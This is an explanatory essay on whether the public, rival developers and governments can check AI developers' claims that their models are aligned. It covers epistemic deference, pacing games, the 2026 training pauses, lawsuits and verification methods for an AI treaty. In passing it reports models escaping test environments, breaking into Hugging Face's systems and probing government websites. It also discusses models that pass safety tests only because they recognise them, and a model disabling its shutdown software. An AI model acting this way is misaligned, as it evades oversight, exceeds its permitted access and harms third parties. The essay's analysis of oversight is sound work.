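The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to rely on an expert without being able to follow the expert's reasons, because a person may still have good reason to think that the expert has good ones. Hardwig believed in the theory of relativity, for example, although he suspected that he lacked the mathematical ability to understand the evidence for it. Experts depend on each other in the same way. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. If rational belief required first-hand evidence, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

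Hardwig thinks a layperson should usually defer to experts. But he thinks a layperson may refuse when an expert has a stake in the answer, or is lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. These concerns matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument. When experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend belief if possible.

A developer that calls its model aligned has a stake in that claim, and experts disagree about how much its tests show. Hardwig points out that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. A citizen might trust a newspaper that relies on METR, which relies partly on Anthropic's tests. If a model behaved well only because it recognized those tests, nobody in the chain would have good evidence that it was aligned, even if everyone were honest.

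For now, people can reasonably believe a developer's claims about everyday faults that users would notice, but they should suspend judgement about whether the model is aligned. They can still use it to draft a letter, but they have reason to hesitate before giving it access to a bank account.

### Choosing between a developer and a critic

Some people can't suspend judgement. A juror or a legislator may have to decide whether to believe a developer that says its model is aligned or a critic who doubts it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts. In this dispute, they come to roughly the following:

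| Evidence | The developer | The critic | Can a citizen use it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Publishes long, technical ones | Publishes objections, often without seeing the private evidence | A little |
| Agreement | Some outside reviewers accept its conclusions | Other researchers share the doubts | Only if the experts think independently |
| Credentials | Has staff with proven skill at building models | Often has similar training | Hardly, as there is no established qualification in judging alignment |
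| Interests | Earns money from a release | May want attention, funding or a rival's customers | Yes |
| Track record | Has some known failures | Has made few precise predictions | Partly |

Only experts can judge most of the statements in an argument about alignment, but novices can follow how the debate goes. Goldman thinks that if one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some sign of who knows more. He warns against relying on how quick and polished the answers are, because a well-coached witness can also answer that way. A developer could help novices by publishing a reply to every objection in an outside review.

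Agreement is easy to overrate. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, however reliable the guru is. What matters is whether a second person would have been less likely to agree if the first had been wrong. Let $D$ mean that a developer calls its model aligned, and $E$ that an evaluator agrees. The strength of the two statements together is

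$$\frac{P(D,E\mid\text{aligned})}{P(D,E\mid\text{misaligned})}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{aligned})}{P(D\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(E\mid D,\text{aligned})}{P(E\mid D,\text{misaligned})}.$$

If the evaluator would agree as often with a mistaken developer as with a correct one, the last fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. In the first example, the announcement raised an outsider's confidence from 50% to only 51%. Agreement from an evaluator who agrees with 95% of developers who are right and 50% of those who are wrong would raise it further, to 67%.

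METR's reviews of Anthropic seem closer to this than to the guru's followers. METR has mostly accepted the company's conclusions about risk, but only after raising its own objections, one of the routes to independence Goldman describes. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition on the pace of AI development aren't 394 independent witnesses, because many presumably heard the same arguments from the same colleagues. Critics who read one another's posts aren't independent witnesses either.

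An expert's interests are the easiest evidence for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is a reason to discount a developer's reassurances. But Goldman warns that a whole field can share a bias, which is much harder for outsiders to spot. Safety researchers, for instance, may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened.

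Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. A novice can't predict an eclipse but can see whether one arrives when an astronomer said it would. The public can often check claims about what a model can do in the same way. Claims about alignment are easier to refute than to confirm, because an incident can reveal that a model was misaligned but no single event can show that one was aligned. The public therefore knows of some cases of misplaced confidence, such as Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, but doesn't know how often developers were right. This favors critics, because someone who doubts every model will seem right whenever one goes wrong.

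Both sides could build a better record by making predictions with numbers and dates. Suppose a developer says each of 20 models has a 95% chance of getting through its first year without a serious incident, and four of them don't. If the estimates were sound and the incidents independent, the chance of four or more failures would be only 1.6%, so the public could reasonably conclude that the developer was overconfident.

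### Well-placed trust

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said people need to trust models more. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more. Savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* describes the opposite mistake, made by parents who rejected the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles.

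To place trust well, people need evidence of someone's honesty, competence, reliability and motives in a form they can assess. O'Neill thinks many systems of accountability fail to provide this. Her example is the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding. The signature may protect the doctor from being sued, but a simpler and honest account of the treatment would give the patient a better reason for trust. She adds that public trust generally fell during the decades when institutions had to report more and more about themselves. That could partly be because the reports exposed real faults, and she accepts that some of the institutions deserved to lose trust.

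A long system card is much like a consent form to most of the people the model could affect. It is still worth publishing, because specialists can read it and tell others what they found. But a developer that wants the public to trust it for good reasons should also publish a page or two in plain language on what it tested, what went wrong and what it still doesn't know. A single safety score would be a poor substitute. O'Neill criticizes school league tables for treating good marks in every subject as equivalent, and an alignment score would similarly assume that a model's lies and its escapes from a sandbox can be measured on the same scale.

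### What people at risk can demand

Hardwig and Goldman are concerned with what a person may believe. What a person may demand is a separate question. A patient can trust a surgeon completely and still have a right to an explanation, because the patient is the one taking the risk. A similar argument from consent applies to AI:

1. A developer that builds a powerful model puts people at risk who never agreed to it and can't avoid it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that Hugging Face had no part in.
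2. Anyone who puts others at risk for the sake of some benefit owes them a justification.
3. If those people could never examine the justification, even through an expert acting for them, it is only an assurance.
4. The developer therefore owes them evidence that they, or somebody acting for them, could examine.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without justifying the risk to each one. But pedestrians can vote on the traffic laws and look up how many people die on the roads. A government could likewise accept the risks of AI on its citizens' behalf, though it would need to see the evidence to do so responsibly.

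People already accept expert judgement in medicine and flight without examining it, and Hardwig would call that rational. A citizen needn't examine the evidence on AI alignment in person either. But crashes are public, so an airline passenger doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's word, and a patient can ask another doctor. Neither example supports accepting a judgement that nobody outside the company can examine.

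Another reply is that waiting for public proof costs lives too. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year, and outside testing delays it by six months. The delay costs 5,000 lives. If a misaligned model could kill 10 million people, the delay is worth that cost only if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than

$$\frac{5{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.0005,$$

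or 0.05 percentage points. That may sound like an easy target, but nobody knows the real numbers, and testing that the model can recognize might not lower the chance at all.

No developer can currently prove that its model is aligned, so demanding proof might mean waiting forever. Delay is a weaker objection to demanding evidence that outsiders can examine, because much of that evidence already exists in developers' files and showing it to a reviewer need not take long. The amount of evidence required can also depend on the danger, with less for a model that summarizes documents than for one that runs a laboratory.

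### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans have little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. When asked how much confidence they had in these companies, 59% chose "not too much" or "none" and only 8% chose "quite a bit" or "a great deal". These figures had hardly changed since August 2024. The question covered all US companies, so some people may have been thinking of a bank or an employer that uses AI. Respondents had even less confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, with 67% choosing "not too much" or "none".

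Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Support that high is impressive for a proposal with a stated drawback. But people who favor independent standards may still disagree about who should set them or do the testing, and the Pew results suggest that many wouldn't be happy to leave this to the government.

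In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll of US adults. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

As O'Neill points out, polls like these measure whom people trust, which is poor evidence of who deserves trust. A careful developer could still be unpopular. The polls are more relevant to the argument from consent, since they suggest that most Americans haven't accepted the risk on the companies' terms.

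### The November lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop the leading developers from building more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair business practices laws. They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and describe incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites.

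The lawsuit also relies on warnings from the companies' own leaders. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports, for example, that Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". A novice using Goldman's test of interests would give such warnings more weight than reassurances, because a company has less obvious reason to alarm people about its own product, though some critics think the alarm helps to sell it. But both remarks are about AI's future in general, so they don't help much in judging whether a model on sale today is aligned.

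The argument from consent also doesn't support a halt, since it requires only evidence that others can examine. Two other legal actions come closer to what it does support. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request is still pending. In October, eight states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If a judge took "ensure" literally, this would also amount to a halt, because no developer can show that today. Florida's request would be easier to enforce, since a judge can find out whether an overseer exists and what it has seen.

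If any of these cases gets far enough for the two sides to exchange evidence, the plaintiffs could ask for the companies' internal test results. A judge might keep those results confidential, but the plaintiffs' experts could probably still examine them.

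## Would checkable evidence let rival developers slow down?

A pacing commitment is a developer's promise to slow or limit the development of more capable models. A developer that slows down without a court order has to worry about what its competitors will do. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced slowdowns in 2026, and whether rivals match them depends partly on what those rivals can check.

A rival might want evidence that another developer's model is safe, that it is dangerous, or that the developer has slowed down. These kinds of evidence can lead the rival to different decisions, and some are harder to get than others. Nobody has a reliable way to show that a model is aligned, and it may take an incident to show that one is dangerous. Checking whether a company has stopped a training run mostly means looking at what its computers are doing.

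### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are for illustration:

| | If the other developer paces | If the other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that paces gets | 4 | 0 |
| A developer that races gets | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both pace. Racing against a pacer earns only 3, perhaps because a rushed model could cause a disaster that hurts its maker too. But a developer that paces alone gets nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the other developer paces, pacing pays when

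$$4p\ge 3p+2(1-p),\quad\text{or}\quad p\ge\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Two developers that would both prefer to pace can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough. Evidence can fix this, and it needn't be very strong. If a developer thinks its rival is 50% likely to pace, evidence twice as likely to come from a pacing rival as from a racing one raises that to two-thirds. Two-thirds is far less than the 99% confidence in alignment that a rival might otherwise want. Each developer has to give the other evidence, though, because each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to believe.

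Evidence about safety changes the payoffs instead of $p$. Suppose each developer learns that the other's model is safe, so racing together is less frightening and its payoff to each rises from 2 to 3. Each must then be 75% sure that the other will pace before it paces too. If falling behind a safe rival is also less frightening, and the lone pacer's payoff rises from 0 to 1, the threshold drops back to two-thirds. Evidence of danger can encourage either pacing or racing. If both developers learn that racing is more dangerous than they thought, and its payoff falls from 2 to 1, each needs to be only 50% sure. But a developer that thinks only its rival is careless may decide to get there first. Two researchers who resigned say that many of Anthropic's staff justify their work this way.

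If being first brings a lasting lead that raises the lone racer's gain from 3 to 5, racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. Even proof that the rival has slowed down gives a developer no reason to do the same, since racing would yield 5 and slowing down would yield 4.

Pacing can still hold if each developer would probably catch the other cheating and would respond by racing. Let $d$ be the chance of detection. A cheat who gets away with it earns 5, and one who is caught ends up in a race and earns 2. Pacing holds when

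$$4\ge 5(1-d)+2d=5-3d,\quad\text{or}\quad d\ge\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A one-in-three chance of detection is enough only if the response comes in time. If the cheat has already gained enough to end up with 3.5 instead of 2, the chance has to be at least two-thirds. If the cheat ends up with 4 or more, even certain detection won't deter it. False alarms also raise the required chance of detection. If an honest developer has a 10% chance of setting off a race through a wrong accusation, its payoff from pacing falls to 3.8, and $d$ has to be at least 40%.

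Nobody knows which of these games developers are playing, perhaps not even their executives, because the answer depends on how likely the executives think a disaster is and how long they think a lead would last. Coordination is also harder with more developers. If a developer has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

### When information makes a race worse

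*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the level of safety the team chose.

More teams and more hostility between them can raise the risk in this model, as one would expect. The surprising result is that more information about capabilities also raises it. Take two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and who regard losing as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, each compares the benefit of a little more safety, $\varepsilon$, with the cost. The benefit is $\varepsilon$ times its one-half chance of winning. The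 cost is a fall of $\varepsilon$ in that chance, times the value of winning, which is its safety level $s$. These balance when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon=s\,\varepsilon,\quad\text{or}\quad s=\tfrac{1}{2},$$

so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the trailing team will drop all its precautions to catch up. The leader can then afford only as much safety as it has lead, which is one-third on average, and the average risk rises to 67%.

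A leader that learns it is 0.8 ahead can be 80% safe, so information isn't always harmful here. But two random teams are usually closer than that, and the leading American developers are often only months apart.

The information in the model is about who is ahead. The model doesn't cover evidence that a team has kept a promise, because its teams can't make promises. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a log that proves a training run has stopped may also show how far the run got. This gives an evaluator a reason to tell rivals whether a company has kept its promise, but as little as possible about how good the company's AI systems are.

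Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, from 2019, treats safety as a collective action problem and lists five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which corresponds to $p$ in the pacing game. The other four correspond to the payoffs: a better result when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for someone who cooperates alone, a smaller gain for someone who exploits others' cooperation, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. Developers that can't produce convincing evidence could therefore try to change the payoffs instead. For example, a developer could pause for a few weeks at a time and extend the pause only if its rivals also paused. If this raised the lone pacer's payoff from 0 to 1 in the original game, the developer would need to be only 50% sure that the others would pace too.

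### What the companies did in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together didn't exist.

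OpenAI slowed down alone anyway, at least for a while. On August 18 it said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this later stage of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some work had resumed by the time of the announcement but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said the pause would affect later releases and not the next ones, and Astra came out 16 days later. OpenAI paused training again after its agents probed government websites, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government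 Sites*.

Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The plan had three steps:

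1. Each developer lets in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone, and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic therefore promised at first to let outsiders watch, without promising to slow down. This order makes sense in the pacing game, where a promise to slow down means little until somebody can check it. Amodei called evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. But rivals did not see Anthropic give anything up until November.

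Leaders of other companies voiced support. Altman had just told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In *Pacing the frontier*, Reece (2026) reports that Altman replied to Amodei that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favorably. But Basu read the White House accord, signed later that month, as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

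Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was the wrong company to set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader clearly benefits from a rule that keeps every developer in its current position. A proposal that benefits its author can still be right, but rivals have good reason to ask whether a limit would slow the leader as much as everyone else.

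On November 30 Anthropic announced a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei proposed a federal law that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. In the meantime, he wrote, Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, though Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) points out. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities.

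How much this slows Anthropic is open to dispute. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, as METR estimated, work that used to take a year would take about 26 weeks. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, that work would take 32 weeks, still 1.6 times the old pace. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait and supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous self-improvement takes six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for six waits of the length Amodei recommends. Apart from the delay, the wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

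Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies copy its safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race as well as to be careful, and that a company can set a good example from second place. In the game, a developer that insists on leading gives its rivals a reason to doubt that it will slow down when doing so would mean losing the lead.

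Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. According to Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, they want to limit how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows. So the two companies agree on pacing but not on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* doubts that every leading developer will settle on one approach. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had attributed part of its recent progress to AI's help in building its own successors.

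Slowing down may cost a company less than its executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after its announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had been volatile since the company went public in November. If investors did reward the announcement, slowing down would be easier to afford, but the announcement would also be less convincing, because a company with no intention of slowing down would have the same reason to make it.

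### What could a rival check?

These promises are much more precise than "our model is aligned", but each leaves room to keep racing:

| Promise | Evidence that an evaluator could examine | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic won't begin pretraining its next model before January | Records of large computing jobs | Further training of existing models, and small experiments that make the later run faster |
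| Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days | Logs of who used the model and for what | Use of a version saved just before training ended, or capabilities research under the name of safety research |
| OpenAI is holding back its largest reinforcement learning run | Records of large computing jobs | Several smaller runs that achieve much the same |

An embedded evaluator could check most of this, though a rival couldn't from a blog post alone. To confirm a six-week delay, even the evaluator would need to know that the company had planned to start six weeks earlier. Otherwise, a company whose chips arrived late could describe the wait as caution. Developers could file their training schedules with an evaluator in advance, much as drug companies register their trials.

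刘 reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI. Some commentators wondered whether a pause for safety might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. The reason for a pause hardly matters to a rival deciding what to do this month, because the run has stopped either way, but it matters a lot for guessing how long the pause will last. A company that stopped because the run was failing will start again as soon as it has a fix, whether or not the model is safer.

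OpenAI has also begun to share each model's perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and Reece thinks it clearly wants Anthropic to do the same. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a series of perplexity figures would give rivals a rough idea of how fast a company's pretraining is improving. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert the figures to a common basis, such as per character. They would also need an outsider to choose the test text after training, or a company could get a good score by training on it.

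However, perplexity would be a poor check on the pauses OpenAI has announced. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's August pause was in reinforcement learning, so ignoring it could have had little effect on the company's perplexity figures.

### Evidence that also helps a rival go faster

Training records that prove a company has slowed down may also teach competitors how to speed up. Anthropic gave this reason for removing most of METR's best evidence about the pace of its research. The pacing game gives an idea of how much damage such leaks could do. If racing against a pacer earns $T$, and a cheat who is caught still gets 2, pacing holds when

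$$d\ge\frac{T-4}{T-2}.$$

With $T$ at 5, the required chance of catching a cheat is one-third, as before. Suppose fuller disclosure raises the actual chance from 30% to 45%, but the cheat learns enough from it to raise $T$ to 6. The required chance is then 50%, so pacing still fails, and the shortfall grows from about 3 percentage points to 5.

The best way around this is probably to let an evaluator see everything but tell rivals very little. It could answer yes or no to an agreed question, such as whether a developer has started any training run above a certain size since a certain date. An evaluator working inside several developers could apply the same definitions to all of them. But rivals would have to trust it completely, and its staff would know enough about every developer to do great harm by leaking. An evaluator that relies on developers for access might also be slow to accuse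 one of them.

Amodei wants time for alignment to catch up, and OpenAI's proposed limits would loosen as confidence in alignment grew. A developer that could show its model was aligned would therefore have a good argument for ending its pause, and rivals would then feel pressure to end theirs. This would be reasonable if the proof were sound, since there is little point in delaying a safe and useful model, but developers might accept weaker evidence. For example, they might end a pause because a model passed a safety test, when it passed only because it recognized the test. Evidence about the current model is also a poor guide to the safety of its successor, which is what a pause in training is meant to improve. Rules for ending a pause could therefore require evidence about the next training run, including how the developer will monitor it and what result would make the developer stop it.

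### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Amodei warned in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Justice Department sued the big carmakers in 1969 for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. An agreement to delay AI models would have a better purpose, but it would resemble the carmakers' agreement because competitors would be promising one another not to innovate too fast.

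A company can still decide on its own to slow down and let an evaluator publish that fact. It takes on more legal risk if it tells rivals about its future releases, or offers to slow down on condition that they do. However, developers in the pacing game need to make just this kind of conditional promise. A developer can reduce the legal risk by announcing less, but its rivals will then have less reason to expect it to slow down.

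A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem and could also change the payoffs. If a developer caught racing lost a further 3 points in fines, it would end up with −1 instead of 2, and the chance of detection needed to keep both developers pacing would fall from one in three to one in six. But an American law would be hard to enforce against developers in other countries.

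## Could an international agreement rest on claims of alignment?

A treaty could cover developers that American law can't reach. But each government would have to check companies, and perhaps military laboratories, in a country it doesn't trust. Since the 1960s, arms negotiators have mostly dealt with this problem by limiting things that inspectors or instruments can count.

### What arms treaties count

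In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could count silos and submarines. The INF treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, so finding one would have proved a violation. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their exact shape. A bomber counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry, which was inaccurate but easy to check.

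Negotiators have also left out of treaties what they couldn't check. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful purpose, but the same culture can go into a vaccine or a weapon, and the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program. Western governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

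Alignment, like a peaceful purpose, can't be counted the way missiles can. Two models can be the same size, be trained on the same chips and still behave differently when nobody is watching, so an inspector could count everything about them without learning which one was aligned. A treaty would have to limit something countable that tends to accompany the danger, such as computing power, or set a test and count the models that pass it.

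### How inspectors could check AI development

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a country might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Ideally, they would have countries approve a safety case before dangerous development goes ahead. But they think researchers understand AI safety too poorly to work out how to verify that, so they use the computing power spent on pretraining as a stand-in for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds ways to search for data centers that a country hasn't declared. The main methods, with Scher and Thiergart's estimates from late 2024 where they gave one, are:

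| Method | What it checks | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips, with inspections of declared data centers | Where the chips are | Possible within a year if governments admit inspectors |
| Chips that report their own location | Where the chips are, without visits | At least two years away, and a stolen key could fake the location |
| Accounts of what chips did, with some jobs rerun | Training | Needs a data center that both sides trust with their secrets |
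| Slow data links between groups of chips | Training, by making large runs impractical | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| Keeping weights inside a monitored data center | Deployment | Needs much stronger security |
| Secure hardware for tests | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions are close, but a state might break them |
| Satellite images and suppliers' records | Undeclared data centers | Available, but likely to miss small sites |
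| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any claim | Has been used in other fields |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while a country could hide an AI data center among many ordinary ones. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 2% of them. Inspectors who look for 150 chips, chosen at random from the register, will probably notice:

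$$1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95$$

Sampling can't find chips that were never on the register. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024 without any central record. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes monitoring smugglers and repair shops as well.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. A data center could keep an account of every job and let inspectors rerun a sample, until the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run. For example, 20,000 chips have 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, 2.16 million chip-hours remain. At $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, those hours allow

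$$2.16\times10^{6}\times 3600\times 4\times10^{14}\approx 3\times10^{24}$$

operations, comfortably below a treaty limit of, say, $10^{25}$. But four such data centers could exceed the limit by training one model together, and Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of distributed training to get easier. Slow links would help. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow ones to the outside can still answer users' questions, but it can't efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that joint training requires.

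Technical progress would also weaken a limit on computing. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer within the limit could build a system that once took eight times as much computing. A limit on pretraining also wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI paused in August.

Whistleblowers could expose a violation even if a country spread its chips over many small sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that some would probably come forward, because countries would sign such a treaty only if many people feared AI. But they might come forward too late. The Soviet scientist who exposed his country's biological weapons program defected 17 years after countries began signing the treaty banning such weapons.

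Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break a treaty. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but that for future systems it could be as hard as alignment in general. A treaty that relied on such refusals would work only if that problem had already been solved.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside

Inspectors face a similar problem when a country promises to dismantle nuclear warheads. They need to know that a container holds a real warhead and not a dummy, but the country won't let them see the design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a physical version of the proofs that can hide a model's weights. In outline:

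1. The inspectors have a reference warhead that they trust is real, and an item to compare with it. They plan to send neutrons through each object and count how many reach each of a set of detectors behind it. The raw counts would reveal the design.
2. To prevent this, the host country privately loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead would let 300 neutrons reach a certain detector, and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads 700.
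3. The inspectors choose at random which set of loaded detectors goes behind which object.
4. They turn on the neutrons and read the totals. Behind a real warhead, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank image. If a dummy lets 450 neutrons through instead of 300, that detector shows about 1,150.

Neutron counts vary randomly, by about 32 either way for a total of 1,000, so an extra 150 would stand out. The random variation doesn't give away the design either. The starting count varies in the same way as the neutron count, and the two add up to the same distribution whatever number $\mu$ of neutrons the warhead lets through on average:

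$$\text{Poisson}(1000-\mu)+\text{Poisson}(\mu)=\text{Poisson}(1000)$$

The host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a dummy warhead. But half the time the inspectors would put that set behind the real warhead and get the wrong totals. Over ten rounds, the host would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection. Glaser and his colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations, and in 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston used real neutrons to tell apart arrangements of metal cubes.

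This method shows only that an item matches the reference. For warheads, inspectors could take the reference from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its own defense. For AI, nobody has a reference model that both sides accept as aligned. Even if they had one, only exact copies of it would pass, and a treaty would have to cover new models. Comparison is more useful for showing that the model in use is the one both sides tested, and a fingerprint of the weights is already a fairly easy way to do that.

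### Three designs for a treaty

A treaty could limit computing, require agreed tests under joint observation, or allow further development only once a country has shown that its current models are aligned.

| Design | What a country could falsify | What it would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit computing | Its register of chips and its account of what they did | Where its chips are and roughly how it uses them |
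| Joint tests | Which model it submits, or how the model behaves in tests | What the model can do, and perhaps how it tests for dangerous abilities |
| Alignment first | Training records, internal results or any other evidence | Training methods, failures and probably access to the weights |

A limit on computing power is the easiest of these to check, but it restricts aligned and misaligned models equally. It would also be awkward for China in particular, because an accurate register of its chips would show the United States which ones had been obtained despite US export controls.

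Joint tests have a partial precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure explosions from a distance. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Two governments could try something similar by planting faults in an open-weight model and seeing whether each other's tests find them.

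Unlike an explosion, though, a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Governments would also have to agree on the wording of the test instructions. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, rarely disabled the shutdown software once testers had told it to allow the shutdown, so whoever wrote the instructions for a treaty test could largely decide whether that model passed.

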